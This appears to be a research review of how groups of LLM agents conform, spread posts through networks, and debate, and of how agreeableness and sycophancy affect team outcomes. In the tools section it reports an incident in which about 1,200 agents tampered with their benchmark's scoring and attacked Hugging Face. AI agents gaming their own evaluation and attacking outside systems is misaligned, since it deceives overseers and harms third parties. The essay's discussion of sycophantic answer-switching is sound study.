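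Later studies disagree about how long such changes last. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) added 80 AI agents to simulated populations of people and then withdrew them. The remaining shift in opinion was only 1% after an early withdrawal and 5.5% after a late one. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, found that in small groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents with memories, average behaviour returned towards its earlier level after committed agents left. These results show that permanent damage should not be expected in general, though they don't refute the theory, which predicts lasting change only where both opinions are stable.

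### What "misaligned" means here

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues call a group misaligned when it holds the opinion that its own model leans against. By this definition, a group that prefers tea is misaligned if its model slightly prefers coffee, and six of the hundred pairs are harmless like this one. Many others are political disputes, such as gun rights, abortion, and capitalism against socialism, in which people disagree about which side is right and a developer may not want the model to take a side. A group could even get stuck on the better side of a question when its model leans toward the worse one.

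The hundred pairs also leave out requests for help in doing harm, which are the main target of safety training. A model that firmly refuses such requests presumably has a strong leaning, and a strong leaning protects a group. The groups De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues studied do show that aligning each agent "provides no guarantee of collective alignment". But we can't infer much from a 60% share of these opinion pairs about how often a group would give up something its developer had trained hard for. Someone would have to measure β and h for harmful requests too.

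It is also unclear whether β measures deference to other agents. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, let six small open models answer a question, inserted six lines asserting a wrong answer, and asked again. When the lines were attributed to no one, the models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when they were only asked to double-check. Attributing the lines to numbered persons lowered the figure to 57.4%, and attributing them to a panel of experts raised it to 79.4%. In a list of 49 opinions, the majority's view is also the text that occurs most often, so part of β could be a response to repetition. This hardly affects forecasts as long as the agents will see similar lists, but it matters a good deal when choosing a remedy. If repetition is the cause, training a model to distrust its peers might do little. Showing each agent a count of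 the opinions instead of the full list might work better, though Hu and Qu did not test this.

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that how strongly models conform also depends on which answer the group has agreed on. The formula cannot represent this because it gives an agent the same β whichever side is ahead.

### Adding arguments, neighbours and stakes

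De Marzo told Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that the 2024 experiments gave agents "two arbitrary options, no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". The 2026 experiments replaced the arbitrary options with real opinions, but still had no memory, stakes or correct answer. Several other research groups have since added these.

Arguments can help a group correct a wrong opinion. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran about 10,000 groups, most with 32 agents. Each agent had its own persona or area of expertise and sent its neighbours a short message giving its opinion and one reason. On mathematics problems, groups with each of the four main models moved from the wrong answer to the correct one more often than the reverse, and agents with the correct answer influenced the others more. On political statements,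 where no answer is correct, majorities moved from left to right more often than from right to left. Exchanging reasons therefore does not stop a group from drifting, and it appears to help mainly when one side has better reasons.

Much of the two-force description still holds after these changes. A version with a leaning for each agent and separate strengths for friendly and unfriendly connections predicted agents' next opinions with 75% to 86% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. With a single strength for all connections, as in the simpler theory, some predictions were close to guesses. El and colleagues predicted opinions about as well in groups where half the agents ran on GPT-5.6-sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. However, they estimated the strengths from the groups' own behaviour and did not test whether questioning an isolated agent would give the same values. When they reran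 a group under the same conditions, chance often led to a different result, so even a good forecast of this kind gives only the likely mix of outcomes.

An agent that knows its current opinion may also hold on to it. The response measured in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) therefore includes a term for the agent's current opinion and separate weights for messages on the correct and wrong sides. A tester can measure both the term and the weights by adding a line to the prompt.

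Limiting whom an agent can see has a less predictable effect. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, gave 36 agents 50 rounds to agree on red or blue. Each agent earned £0.20 if all agreed on its assigned favourite colour, £0.15 if all agreed on the other, and nothing if they failed to agree. Agents saw only their neighbours' choices and a record of the last ten rounds. De Marzo had told Dolan that goals or rewards should make coordination easier, but with these competing rewards, six open models reached agreement in only 165 of 2,160 games. ChatGPT 5.6-sol followed its neighbours' majority more closely and reached agreement in 129 of 180 games.

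Even so, close majority-following failed in one kind of network. When ChatGPT 5.6-sol agents formed nine tight clusters of four with few links between them and could not send messages, they reached agreement in none of 30 games. In a network with a few well-connected hubs, also without messages, they did so in 28 of 30. An agent in a cluster sees mostly the other members of that cluster, so once they share a colour, following the majority means keeping it. The group stays split even though nearly every agent agrees with most of its neighbours. The equation for m cannot describe this state, because it assumes that every agent sees the same balance of opinion. When neighbours could exchange messages, the clustered agents reached agreement in 18 of 30 games, partly because they passed on what they knew about other clusters.

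*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) draws the conclusion in its title from tests of eight models of at most nine billion parameters. Each agent stated how confident it was in a claim, rather than picking a side, then read a peer's view and revised its own. Agents sometimes moved away from the peer's view or ended up more extreme than either starting view. Dhayalkar used these responses to simulate groups of 10,000 agents. For four of the models, the groups became confident in false claims however the agents were connected, because a small upward drift in confidence at each exchange added up.

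The two studies are easier to reconcile if we compare each model's own leaning towards one answer with the pull of its neighbours. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) placed agents on a square grid, where each saw its four neighbours' yes-or-no answers and gave its own. In all three small models tested, the leaning was far stronger than the pull of any one neighbour. For Llama 3.1 8B at the lowest temperature, four neighbours who all disagreed with the leaning would together have counted for only about half as much. Such a group gives the answer its model favours, and the network makes little difference. ChatGPT 5.6-sol follows its neighbours far more closely, so a forecast for a model like that also needs to include who sees whom.

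## Reposting on networks: predicting a group from one agent's answers

In November 2026, Baumann and Starnini tested how well a forecast works when it includes who sees whose posts. They simulated a social network of 1,000 agents and let a political post spread through it. At the start, some randomly chosen agents, the *seed*, had already shared the post. Every other agent decided whether to share it when an account it followed first did, and decided again each time another did. Agents could not undo a share, and the run ended when a round added no new sharers. This process, called a *cascade*, could stop near the seed or spread across the network.

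Every agent ran on mistral:7b, a small open model. The prompt contained an instruction to act as a social media user who tries to maximise engagement, the post, and the number of accounts the agent follows that supported the post. The agent answered YES or NO. It had no memory of earlier decisions and saw no arguments.

Baumann and Starnini used three kinds of network. Two of them connect agents at random, with an average of two contacts per agent in the sparse version and five in the denser one. In the third, most agents have three to five contacts, but a few, called *hubs*, have dozens. The largest hub had 155.

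### Two of ten is not twenty of a hundred

Before forecasting, Baumann and Starnini used the group's exact prompt to measure the conditional response f(m, k), the chance that an agent shares a post when m of its k contacts have shared it. They ran 200 queries for each combination of m and k, or about two million queries per post to cover every number of contacts in their networks.

When these agents had more contacts, more of those contacts had to share a post before the agent was likely to share it too, but they made up a much smaller fraction of the total. Older theories of how behaviour spreads usually assume that either the number or the fraction is fixed. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about six or seven of them had, while an agent with 152 contacts needed between 12 and 18. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared, an agent shared with a probability of at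 most 0.01. When 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post.

The wording of the post affected agents with few contacts most. The table gives their measured reposting probabilities and the smallest seed needed for each post to reach half the agents, calculated as described below.

| Post | Shares if 1 of 2 contacts has | Shares if 1 of 3 has | Seed needed, sparse network | Seed needed, denser network | Seed needed, hub network |
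|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Migration must be limited." | 41% | 20% | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| "Migration must be stopped." | 4% | 2% | over 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| "The police should be defunded." | 69% | 23% | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 100% | 82% | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

### From single answers to a cascade

An agent may get several chances to share, so f has to be converted into the probability that the agent has shared by the time m of its contacts have. That is one minus the probability that it declined every time:

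F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

For example, if the probabilities at the first three sharing contacts were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the probability that the agent had shared by the third would be 57% (1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6).

There are then two ways to forecast the cascade. The first is to rerun it with a random draw from the table of f in place of each call to the language model. The second is mean-field theory, in a version that allows for different numbers of contacts. Let s be the seed as a fraction of all agents, and let q be the probability that the agent at the end of a randomly chosen link has shared. Then

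q = s + (1 − s) Σₖ rₖ A(k, q)

Here rₖ is the proportion of links that lead to an agent with k contacts. Hubs have many links, so they make up a larger proportion of link ends than of agents. A(k, q) is the probability that an agent with k contacts ends up sharing. To find it, we assume that each of the agent's other k − 1 contacts has shared with probability q, then average F(m, k) over m, the number that have shared, weighting each m by its probability. If we start with q = 0 and repeatedly feed the result back into the equation, we reach the lowest solution, which is where a cascade that grows from its seed stops. A similar average over agents instead of links then gives the final proportion of the group that shares.

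The equation also explains why the gun post behaves so differently on the sparse network. Suppose every agent had exactly three contacts. An agent that shared the post because of one contact could influence the other two, and each would share it with probability 0.82. Each new sharer would lead to 1.64 more on average, so even a tiny seed would spread. For "Migration must be limited" the average would be 0.40, and a small cascade would die out. On the actual sparse network, where many agents have only one contact, the average is 0.79 for the gun post and at most 0.33 for the others. The gun post's average is close enough to 1 for a seed of 1.6% to spread it to about 73% of the agents.

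Both forecasts came close to the full runs, in which a language model made every decision. On the denser random network, the seed needed for a post to reach half the agents ranged from 5.9% to 20.6% in the full runs and from 5.8% to 21.1% in the theory. On the hub network, the ranges were 5.6% to 14.7% and 4.4% to 13.3%. Baumann and Starnini attribute the differences near the tipping points to the limited size of the groups, which makes a sudden jump more gradual. They don't explain why the police post and, to a lesser extent, "Migration must be limited" spread slightly earlier than the measured response predicts. Measurement error may be part of the reason, because each estimate of f has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points and cascades magnify small errors near a tipping point.

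As Baumann and Starnini acknowledge, this success is less surprising than it looks, because the agents can respond only to the post, m and k. Each decision is in effect a random draw with probability f(m, k), so a simulation that draws with the same probabilities is the same process.

Even so, the result matters for the claim that tests of a single agent can't reveal group effects. A tester who shows the model a post and asks whether it would share it gets one number, which doesn't reveal a tipping point. If the tester adds a line about what the agent's contacts have done, the single model's answers provide everything needed to calculate the tipping point. The first test missed the group effect because of the question it used, and adding more agents was not the only way to fix that. The tester still has to do the calculation, since no single answer shows a cascade.

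The measurement doesn't necessarily take fewer queries than running the group. On a network of 1,000 agents with six contacts each, a cascade needs at most about 6,000 decisions, so two million queries would be enough for more than 300 full runs. The table is worth making when someone wants forecasts for many networks or very large ones, because it covers any network whose numbers of contacts it includes.

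### The cost of ignoring the number of contacts

Earlier forecasts, for fully connected groups and for random pairs, assumed that every agent responds in the same way. To see how this assumption would affect forecasts on a network, Baumann and Starnini averaged their measured curves so that an agent's probability of reposting depended only on the fraction m/k. They then recalculated the cascades.

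The averaged response did worst on the hub network. Agents with ten or more contacts make up 11% of that network but 94% of the weight in the average, because the average weights each number of contacts equally, however few agents have it. The average therefore resembles the response of a hub, and hubs share when only a small fraction of their contacts have. It predicts that a seed of 1% or less is enough for any of the four posts, whereas the full response predicts that 4% to 13% is needed. On the sparse network, the average instead underestimates sharing of the gun post. It puts the probability of sharing at 45% when one contact in three has shared, compared with the measured 82%, and so fails to predict the large cascade.

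A plain average is a weak baseline, so Baumann and Starnini also tried other forecasts. Weighting each number of contacts by how often a link leads to an agent with that many reduced the mean error in the forecast size from 14% of the agents to about 8%. Using the response of an agent with 155 contacts for everyone, as if the tester had measured it in one large group, was usually less accurate than the plain average. This method forecast that every post would spread through every network from the smallest seed if they applied the response by the fraction of contacts who had reposted, and that hardly anything would spread if they applied it by the number.

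It would be convenient to correct such forecasts with a factor worked out from the network alone. Baumann and Starnini show why this fails. To a first approximation, the error in the final size is

Σ W(m, k) × [F(m, k) − F̄(m, k)]

where F̄ comes from the averaged response. The weight W is large for the combinations of m and k that a cascade actually passes through, and it grows near a tipping point. Two posts may depend on the number of contacts equally strongly overall but differ in where they do so, which gives them different errors. On the same network, the error for a given strength of dependence varied between posts by a factor of about two.

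The network also affects how easily a few agents can sway a group. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* put naming-game agents on a hub network and added committed agents to overturn an established word. A median of 3% of the group was enough when the committed agents were at the hubs, compared with 16% at random positions and 35% among the least connected agents. The study gives every agent the same table of responses regardless of its position, which is reasonable in the naming game because the prompt doesn't include the number of neighbours an agent has.

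### When agents exchange arguments

Forecasting is harder when agents write to one another. El and colleagues fitted a formula to groups that exchanged short messages. Its predictions were 75% to 86% accurate one round ahead, but only 61% to 77% accurate when it started from the opening opinions and used its own predictions as input for later rounds. It still reproduced the overall mix of outcomes, such as how many groups changed their majority, with an average error of about three to five percentage points.

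Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, examined this gap using 9,455 of those runs, each with 32 agents and eight rounds. He fitted simple formulas for the probability of an agent's next opinion. One used the agent's own opinions and the group average, another added the neighbours' opinions, and a third added opinions from earlier rounds. He tested each formula on questions it had not been fitted to, first on single decisions and then by letting it generate the whole run from the opening opinions.

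Adding neighbours' opinions improved predictions of single decisions in all 16 combinations of four models, two kinds of question and two kinds of test. Group forecasts improved in 14 of the combinations, but by clearly more than chance in only six. On a scale from −1 to 1, the error in the group's average opinion fell by only about 0.03 on new questions, leaving errors of 0.13 to 0.49. When the kind of network was also new, the improvement could have been due to chance. Adding earlier rounds improved predictions of single decisions but did not noticeably improve group forecasts.

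For Llama 3.1 8B on political statements and new networks, taking neighbours' opinions into account improved the individual predictions but raised the group error from 0.42 to 0.53. A formula that ignored all other agents had a group error of only 0.17. Itkin chose this setting to illustrate such a reversal, so it isn't typical.

A formula that generates a whole run feeds on its own earlier mistakes, and a small lean in one direction can build up. Itkin uses a standard inequality to show how little accuracy on single decisions guarantees:

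error in the expected group outcome ≤ R √(D/2)

R is the range of possible outcomes. D measures how far the formula's probabilities are from the true ones, summed over every agent and round, plus a term for agents whose simultaneous choices are linked. With 32 agents and eight rounds, there are 256 decisions, so D would be 2.56 even if each contributed only 0.01. For an average opinion between −1 and 1, the limit would then be 2.26, which is larger than the greatest possible error of 2.

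Itkin also ran new groups on 24 further statements. In groups running a Qwen model, he let the forecasts use the first three rounds and scored them on the next three. A rule with two probabilities, one for agents that currently agreed and one for those that disagreed, was more accurate than the formula that included neighbours' opinions, even after he adjusted that formula to the same three rounds. The formula's squared error was more than ten times as large. For a Gemma model, neither was reliably more accurate.

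These results don't contradict Baumann and Starnini's. Itkin fitted his formulas to what groups did, not to measurements of an isolated agent's response. The formulas also include which side each neighbour took but not what it wrote. He also gave single agents the same situations twice, once with their neighbours' actual messages and once with bare statements of agreement or disagreement. The bare statements raised the Gemma model's rate of agreement by 10.5 percentage points and left the Qwen model's unchanged on average. The whole increase came from situations recorded in Qwen groups, so the effect of the text may depend on which model wrote it, which a response measured only from counts would miss.

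### Memory, mixed models and tools

The more interactions an agent remembers, the more situations a tester has to cover. The naming game with two words and five remembered interactions had 1,365 such situations. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) gave agents ten letters and up to ten remembered interactions, which allows 100¹⁰ different full memories, too many to query. Still, most choices fit a simple rule well: the agents, running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, tended to pick the letter their partners had used most often in recent interactions.

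Memory length also matters, and its effect depends on the network. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert lengthened the memory of agents in groups of 16 from two interactions to ten. In networks with little clustering and short paths between agents, the groups then took 615 rounds to settle instead of 419. In tightly clustered networks they took 190 rounds instead of 926, though they usually settled with several letters still in use. Someone who measured agents with short memories could therefore be wrong about which network settles faster when memories are longer.

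Memory can also make the calculation wrong even when the single-agent measurements are accurate. Large groups of Llama 3.1 agents choosing between *old* and *young* never agree when partners are random. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, the same agents agreed in every run when each always met the same four neighbours, even in groups of 100,000. No run reached agreement when the program reshuffled the neighbours before every interaction. Neighbours who keep meeting build up similar memories, and a mean-field calculation misses this because it treats every partner as a fresh random draw. A simulation that tracks who meets whom predicts the outcome correctly from the same table of single-agent responses.

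To predict how a mixed group will behave, a tester needs to measure how each model responds to other agents' answers, and perhaps to do so for each pairing. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) had seven open models classify short texts, for example as sarcastic or literal. They then showed each model the opposite answer from another agent, with an explanation, and asked it to reconsider. Their influence score runs from 0, if the model never changes its answer, to 1, if it always does. Gemma 27B's average score on sarcasm was 0.89. An ordinary consistency test would have suggested that it was hard to sway, because it almost always repeated its answer when asked ten times alone.

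The score depended more on the model receiving the message than on the one sending it, but it also depended on the pairing. Other models swayed Llama 70B 13% to 27% more easily than another copy of itself did, while they swayed OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b less easily than its own copy did. This comparison is a little unfair, because two copies of one model can disagree only about texts on which that model's answers vary. Small changes to the prompt also had large effects. When Qwen 72B faced Llama 70B on sarcasm, its score was 0.13 if the prompt included its own earlier answer and 0.76 if it did not.

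Laustsen and colleagues conclude that the behaviour of interacting models "cannot be inferred from their individual properties". That holds for properties such as size and consistency. But each of their scores comes from one model reading one message, so it is another conditional response. A tester can measure it without running a group by first collecting sample messages. Forecasting can also work when a group mixes models. In groups split between GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, El and colleagues' formula still predicted 67% to 70% of opinions from the opening state alone.

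Tools are probably the hardest addition to account for, because agents that can write files and run programs create new situations for one another. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* cites an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They organised joint projects to tamper with the scoring of their own benchmark, which led to a successful attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. A tester could have given any one of those messages to a single agent, but only by thinking of it in advance.

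## Agreeableness in teams, debates and bargaining

In most of the experiments so far, agents saw one another's choices but no arguments. Agents that share a task also criticise, concede and bargain, and how they do this may depend on how agreeable they are. In Smallville, Isabella rarely said no to the other agents. Park and colleagues never varied their agents' agreeableness, but later researchers have.

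*Agreeableness*, one of the Big Five traits, covers trust, concern for others, sympathy and a preference for cooperation over conflict. *Sycophancy* is agreeing with someone at the expense of accuracy or of the task. A colleague can be agreeable without being sycophantic, for example by kindly pointing out that a sum is wrong. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) warns that politeness and cooperation can resemble sycophancy and still be useful.

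Agreeableness and sycophancy often go together. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, had 13 small open models play 275 characters, scored each character's agreeableness with a questionnaire, and then presented opinions followed by a request to agree. In nine models, the more agreeable characters agreed more often, with a correlation as high as 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model, the relation was reversed. Most of the prompts had no correct answer, so this test can hardly separate sycophancy from ordinary agreement. Most models also agreed less when playing a character than they did by default. Llama 3.1 8B agreed 36% of the time as a plain assistant and 5% on average in character.

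### Teams told to be unkind

Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, tested whether agreeableness changes what a team achieves. They used four models from 2024 and 2025 and set the trait with seven adjectives in the prompt. For low agreeableness, the prompt described every agent in the team as "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish" and so on, and for high agreeableness it used the opposite adjectives.

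The teams did three kinds of work. In coding, three agents planned a program and wrote it in a shared file. In research, five agents developed a research idea through discussion. In both tasks, a language model counted the milestones the team reached. In bargaining, a buyer and a seller haggled over a product until they agreed or gave up.

| Model | Coding milestones, default | Coding, low agreeableness | Research milestones, default | Research, low agreeableness | Deals, default | Deals, low agreeableness |
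|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.1 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 37% | 1% |
| Grok-3 | 14.2 | 10.9 | 17.0 | 11.8 | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.1 | 8.8 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 18% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 31% | 0% |

For every model, low agreeableness changed how the agents talked. In GPT-4o's coding teams, for example, disagreements rose from almost none to 45% of what the agents did in their messages, and acceptances of another agent's contribution fell from 56% to 7%. GPT-4o's research teams reached 66% fewer milestones. Agents kept making proposals, but they accepted so few that the team rarely combined them into a shared plan.

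Keluskar and colleagues argue that writing code protects a team's work from the effects of rude discussion. A program has to follow the rules of the programming language and meet a specification, which limits what the agents can write, however rudely they discuss it. A research idea has no such constraints, so its quality depends on the discussion. Bargaining also has formal moves, but a deal requires one agent to accept an offer, and low agreeableness directly affects that decision. Disagreeable GPT-4o agents moved away from their opening offer in 90% of runs, nearly as often as default agents, but accepted an offer in only 1%.

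The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Coding milestones also fell in three of the four models, by 14%, 23% and 27%. Only Grok's fall was statistically significant, but with five coding tasks the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Only GPT-4o showed a sharp contrast between research and coding. Grok lost almost as much in coding as in research, and Claude lost nothing in either.

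Some prompted traits also seem to affect how well teams write code. Ding, Zimmermann and Ahmed (2026), in *Agents with Feelings?*, gave coding teams 54 combinations of personality and emotion. The best and worst combinations differed by 7 to 11 percentage points in the share of programs that worked. Some of that gap is chance, because the best and worst of any 54 noisy results would differ. The study left out agreeableness because earlier research had found no consistent link between it and programming aptitude in people.

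High agreeableness had little effect on coding or research, but it raised the share of bargaining runs that ended in a deal from 37% to 71% for GPT-4o's agents and from 31% to 60% for Claude's. More deals are not necessarily better for the agents' owners, because any money one side gains is lost by the other, and a deal counts as a success even if an agent accepts a bad price.

### Is it disagreement or hostility?

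Words such as "cold" and "harsh" describe hostility as well as low agreeableness, so the teams may have failed because of hostility rather than low agreeableness. "Very uncooperative" is also close to an instruction to fail at a joint task.

Keluskar and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with agents described as "direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus" and as preferring efficiency to diplomacy. GPT-4o's research teams recovered most of what they had lost, reaching 8.9 milestones, while Grok's and DeepSeek's stayed almost as low as before. Agents still made deals less than half as often as they did by default, at 16% for GPT-4o, 10% for Claude and 7% for DeepSeek. Hostile wording accounts for much of the damage in some models and little in others. But the milder prompt may also describe a different trait, since someone can be candid and sceptical and still be kind.

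In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) addressed the same problem by describing each personality in neutral words, with one strength and one weakness. The agreeable candidate was warm and accommodating but "reluctant to voice disagreement even when it might be useful". An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a partner from six candidates that it knew differed only in personality. It never chose the agreeable one in 375 trials. When the choosing agent had no assigned personality, it picked the conscientious candidate 69% of the time.

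This describes high agreeableness fairly, but it doesn't settle the objection, because none of the six candidates was low in agreeableness. The stated weakness may also have made the agent less likely to choose an agreeable partner. Wang and colleagues didn't let the partners work together, so an agreeable partner might have done well. In human teams, average agreeableness correlates weakly and positively with performance. Wang and colleagues cite correlations of 0.24 from a 2006 review of many studies and 0.08 from a 2024 one.

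In a pilot, Keluskar and colleagues added a single disagreeable agent to an otherwise default team, trying three positions one at a time. None of the 18 combinations of model, task and position did better than the default team, although a disagreeable member might be expected to help by pointing out mistakes. They recommend the lead position, where the agent usually did less damage. GPT-4o's research teams, for example, reached 9.7 milestones with the disagreeable agent in the lead and 4.2 with it in the next position. A test of the disagreeable agent alone could not have revealed this difference, because its prompted personality was the same in each position.

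### How a debate loses a correct answer

When a task has a correct answer, the risk can be the opposite. In a typical debate, each agent first answers a question alone and explains its reasoning. In the next round, each reads the others' answers and explanations and answers again. After a fixed number of rounds, the agents vote or another agent acts as judge.

Suppose one of three agents correctly calculates a sum as 24, while the other two make the same mistake and get 18. The debate works if the first agent points out the mistake and the others accept the correction. But if the first agent takes the two matching answers as proof that it is wrong, all three agents answer 18 after the second round. The unanimous vote then looks more trustworthy than the original split.

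An agent's readiness to change its answer can therefore help or harm. Let v be the probability that an agent with a correct answer drops it in the next round, and r the probability that an agent with a wrong answer corrects it. If a share a of the agents is correct now, the expected share in the next round is

a(1 − v) + (1 − a)r

If agents switch from correct to wrong answers at a constant rate v, and from wrong to correct ones at a constant rate r, the share of correct answers settles at a = r/(r + v), where losses and gains balance. Frequent changes of answer do no harm as long as they are mostly towards correct answers.

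The usual tests of sycophancy measure only one side of this balance. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), for example, takes the questions that a model reliably answers correctly and counts how many it gets wrong after someone states a wrong opinion. This count resembles v but leaves out r. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score, even though it would never learn from a colleague. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), how much a model yields also depends on the number of turns, the kind of feedback and the chances to reconsider, so v is not a fixed property of the model.

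### Peacemakers and troublemakers

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy between agents using Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Two or three agents debated multiple-choice questions for five rounds. The main measure, the *disagreement collapse rate*, looked at questions on which the agents initially disagreed and at least one was right. It was the share of these questions on which the agents did not all agree on the correct answer by the end.

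In debates between two agents without a judge, this happened on 55% to 86% of such questions. The word "collapsed" is a little misleading, because it also covers debates in which a wrong agent refuses to give way. Accuracy is easier to interpret. On commonsense questions, pairs of Qwen agents scored 83.6%, compared with 85.5% for a single agent. Groups of three did about as well as a single agent on these questions and better on harder ones, where three Qwen agents scored 72.1% and a single agent scored 66.5%. Some of that gain may come from voting, since three agents that never spoke to each other could also outvote one agent's mistake.

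Yao and colleagues varied sycophancy with eight prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony above accuracy. The worst combinations mostly consisted of very sycophantic agents. Two Qwen agents scored lowest on commonsense questions when both were peacemakers, at 82.0%, but their best combination reached only 83.9%. Pairs with one agent on each model scored between 79.0% and 82.1%, and did best when both were troublemakers. The largest gap between combinations in any test was 5.9 points, on the harder questions.

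Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers with troublemakers because many of their best combinations did. This advice is less secure than the warning against pairs of peacemakers, since they tried up to 81 combinations for each pair of models and the top one probably did best partly by luck. In some cases, adding a judge helped more than changing personalities. A judge raised the Qwen and Llama pair's score on commonsense questions from 81.0% to 86.5%, and how sycophantic the prompt told the judge to be made little difference.

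### Agents that correct themselves alone

A debate gives agents both other opinions and a second chance to think. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated these two effects. Teams of ten agents, all running on the same small model, answered hard mathematics and science questions over three rounds and then voted. In the debate version, each agent read the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine. In the self-correction version, each agent saw only its own previous answer. In a third version, each agent saw other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems.

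| Questions | Model | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Mathematics | Ministral 3 8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Science and logic | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Science and logic | Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |
| Science and logic | Ministral 3 8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |

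Self-correction beat debate in all six comparisons, although Llama's differences could be due to chance. Debate also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), because every agent had to read so much.

Qwen's results on science and logic are the clearest sign of agents yielding too readily. By the end of a debate, 90% of a team's agents agreed on an answer, compared with 82% after self-correction, but the team was right less often than after self-correction. Agents dropped correct answers 12.9% of the time and corrected wrong ones 18.9% of the time. At these rates, the formula gives a long-run share of 59% correct, and 60% of agents were correct after the last round. For Llama, the rates were 21.4% and 15.8%, the formula gives 42%, and the actual share was 44%. The formula's results are not forecasts, because the rates come from the same debates.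 To forecast the share, a tester would have to measure both rates in advance by showing one agent invented answers from colleagues, some right and some wrong.

Ministral's collapse in mathematics is the most dramatic result but weak evidence about sycophancy. Its agents agreed with one another less after debate than after self-correction, so they weren't simply joining the majority. Bertalanič and Fortuna also found that a tight length limit cut off many of the model's answers, and the mathematics test kept that limit.

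They also report how often a team voted for a wrong answer even though at least one agent had the right one. For Llama on science and logic, at least one agent was right on 69% of questions, while the team was right on 45%. The gap overstates how much knowledge was lost in the vote, because if ten agents guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time.

Telling agents to value correctness may not be enough to stop them yielding. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports an experiment whose prompt offered debaters a payoff for correct answers and told them to maximise it. They still switched from correct to incorrect answers about as often as they did without that prompt.

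Newer models may behave differently. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had two or three agents discuss 50 political and social questions, using three versions of GPT-5.6 and two other recent models. Agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when the prompt asked for common ground, and in 10% to 19% when it asked them to stress-test one another's positions. Yet in every set-up, agents ended on the option they had started with in more than 90% of comparisons. How agreeable a discussion sounds can therefore be a poor guide to whether any agent has changed its position. These questions had no correct answers, so the result doesn't show that the same models would defend a correct answer when there is one.

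Agents can also agree too early without anyone giving in. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave every agent in a group the same facts favouring a wrong choice, plus a few facts of its own that pointed to the right one when combined with the others'. Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The agents settled on what they all knew and did not ask what the others might know. A model's performance alone did not reliably predict how well its groups did. More structured communication improved the results considerably, which suggests that the agents needed a routine for sharing information, whether or not they were too agreeable. Li and colleagues did not vary agreeableness.

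### Agreeable individuals in an uncooperative group

Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, tested agreeableness in a larger group. They placed 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash in a two-dimensional space. At each step, an agent moved and played the Prisoner's Dilemma with everyone nearby. In this game, two players do well if both cooperate, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The prompt gave each agent random scores from 0 to 1 on the Big Five and described 0.5 as the human average.

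When agents remembered one past encounter with each neighbour, agreeableness correlated with cooperation at r = 0.55, which means it accounted for about 30% of the variation in cooperation between agents. This is a strong correlation for personality research, but it doesn't establish that a group of agreeable agents would be cooperative.

But in the same runs, only 26% of choices were cooperative. A correlation compares the members of a group with one another, so it doesn't measure how much they cooperate overall. Agents with no memory cooperated 90% of the time, and agents that remembered three encounters cooperated 8% of the time. The program drew the agents' scores from the same distribution in both cases, so their average agreeableness was about the same.

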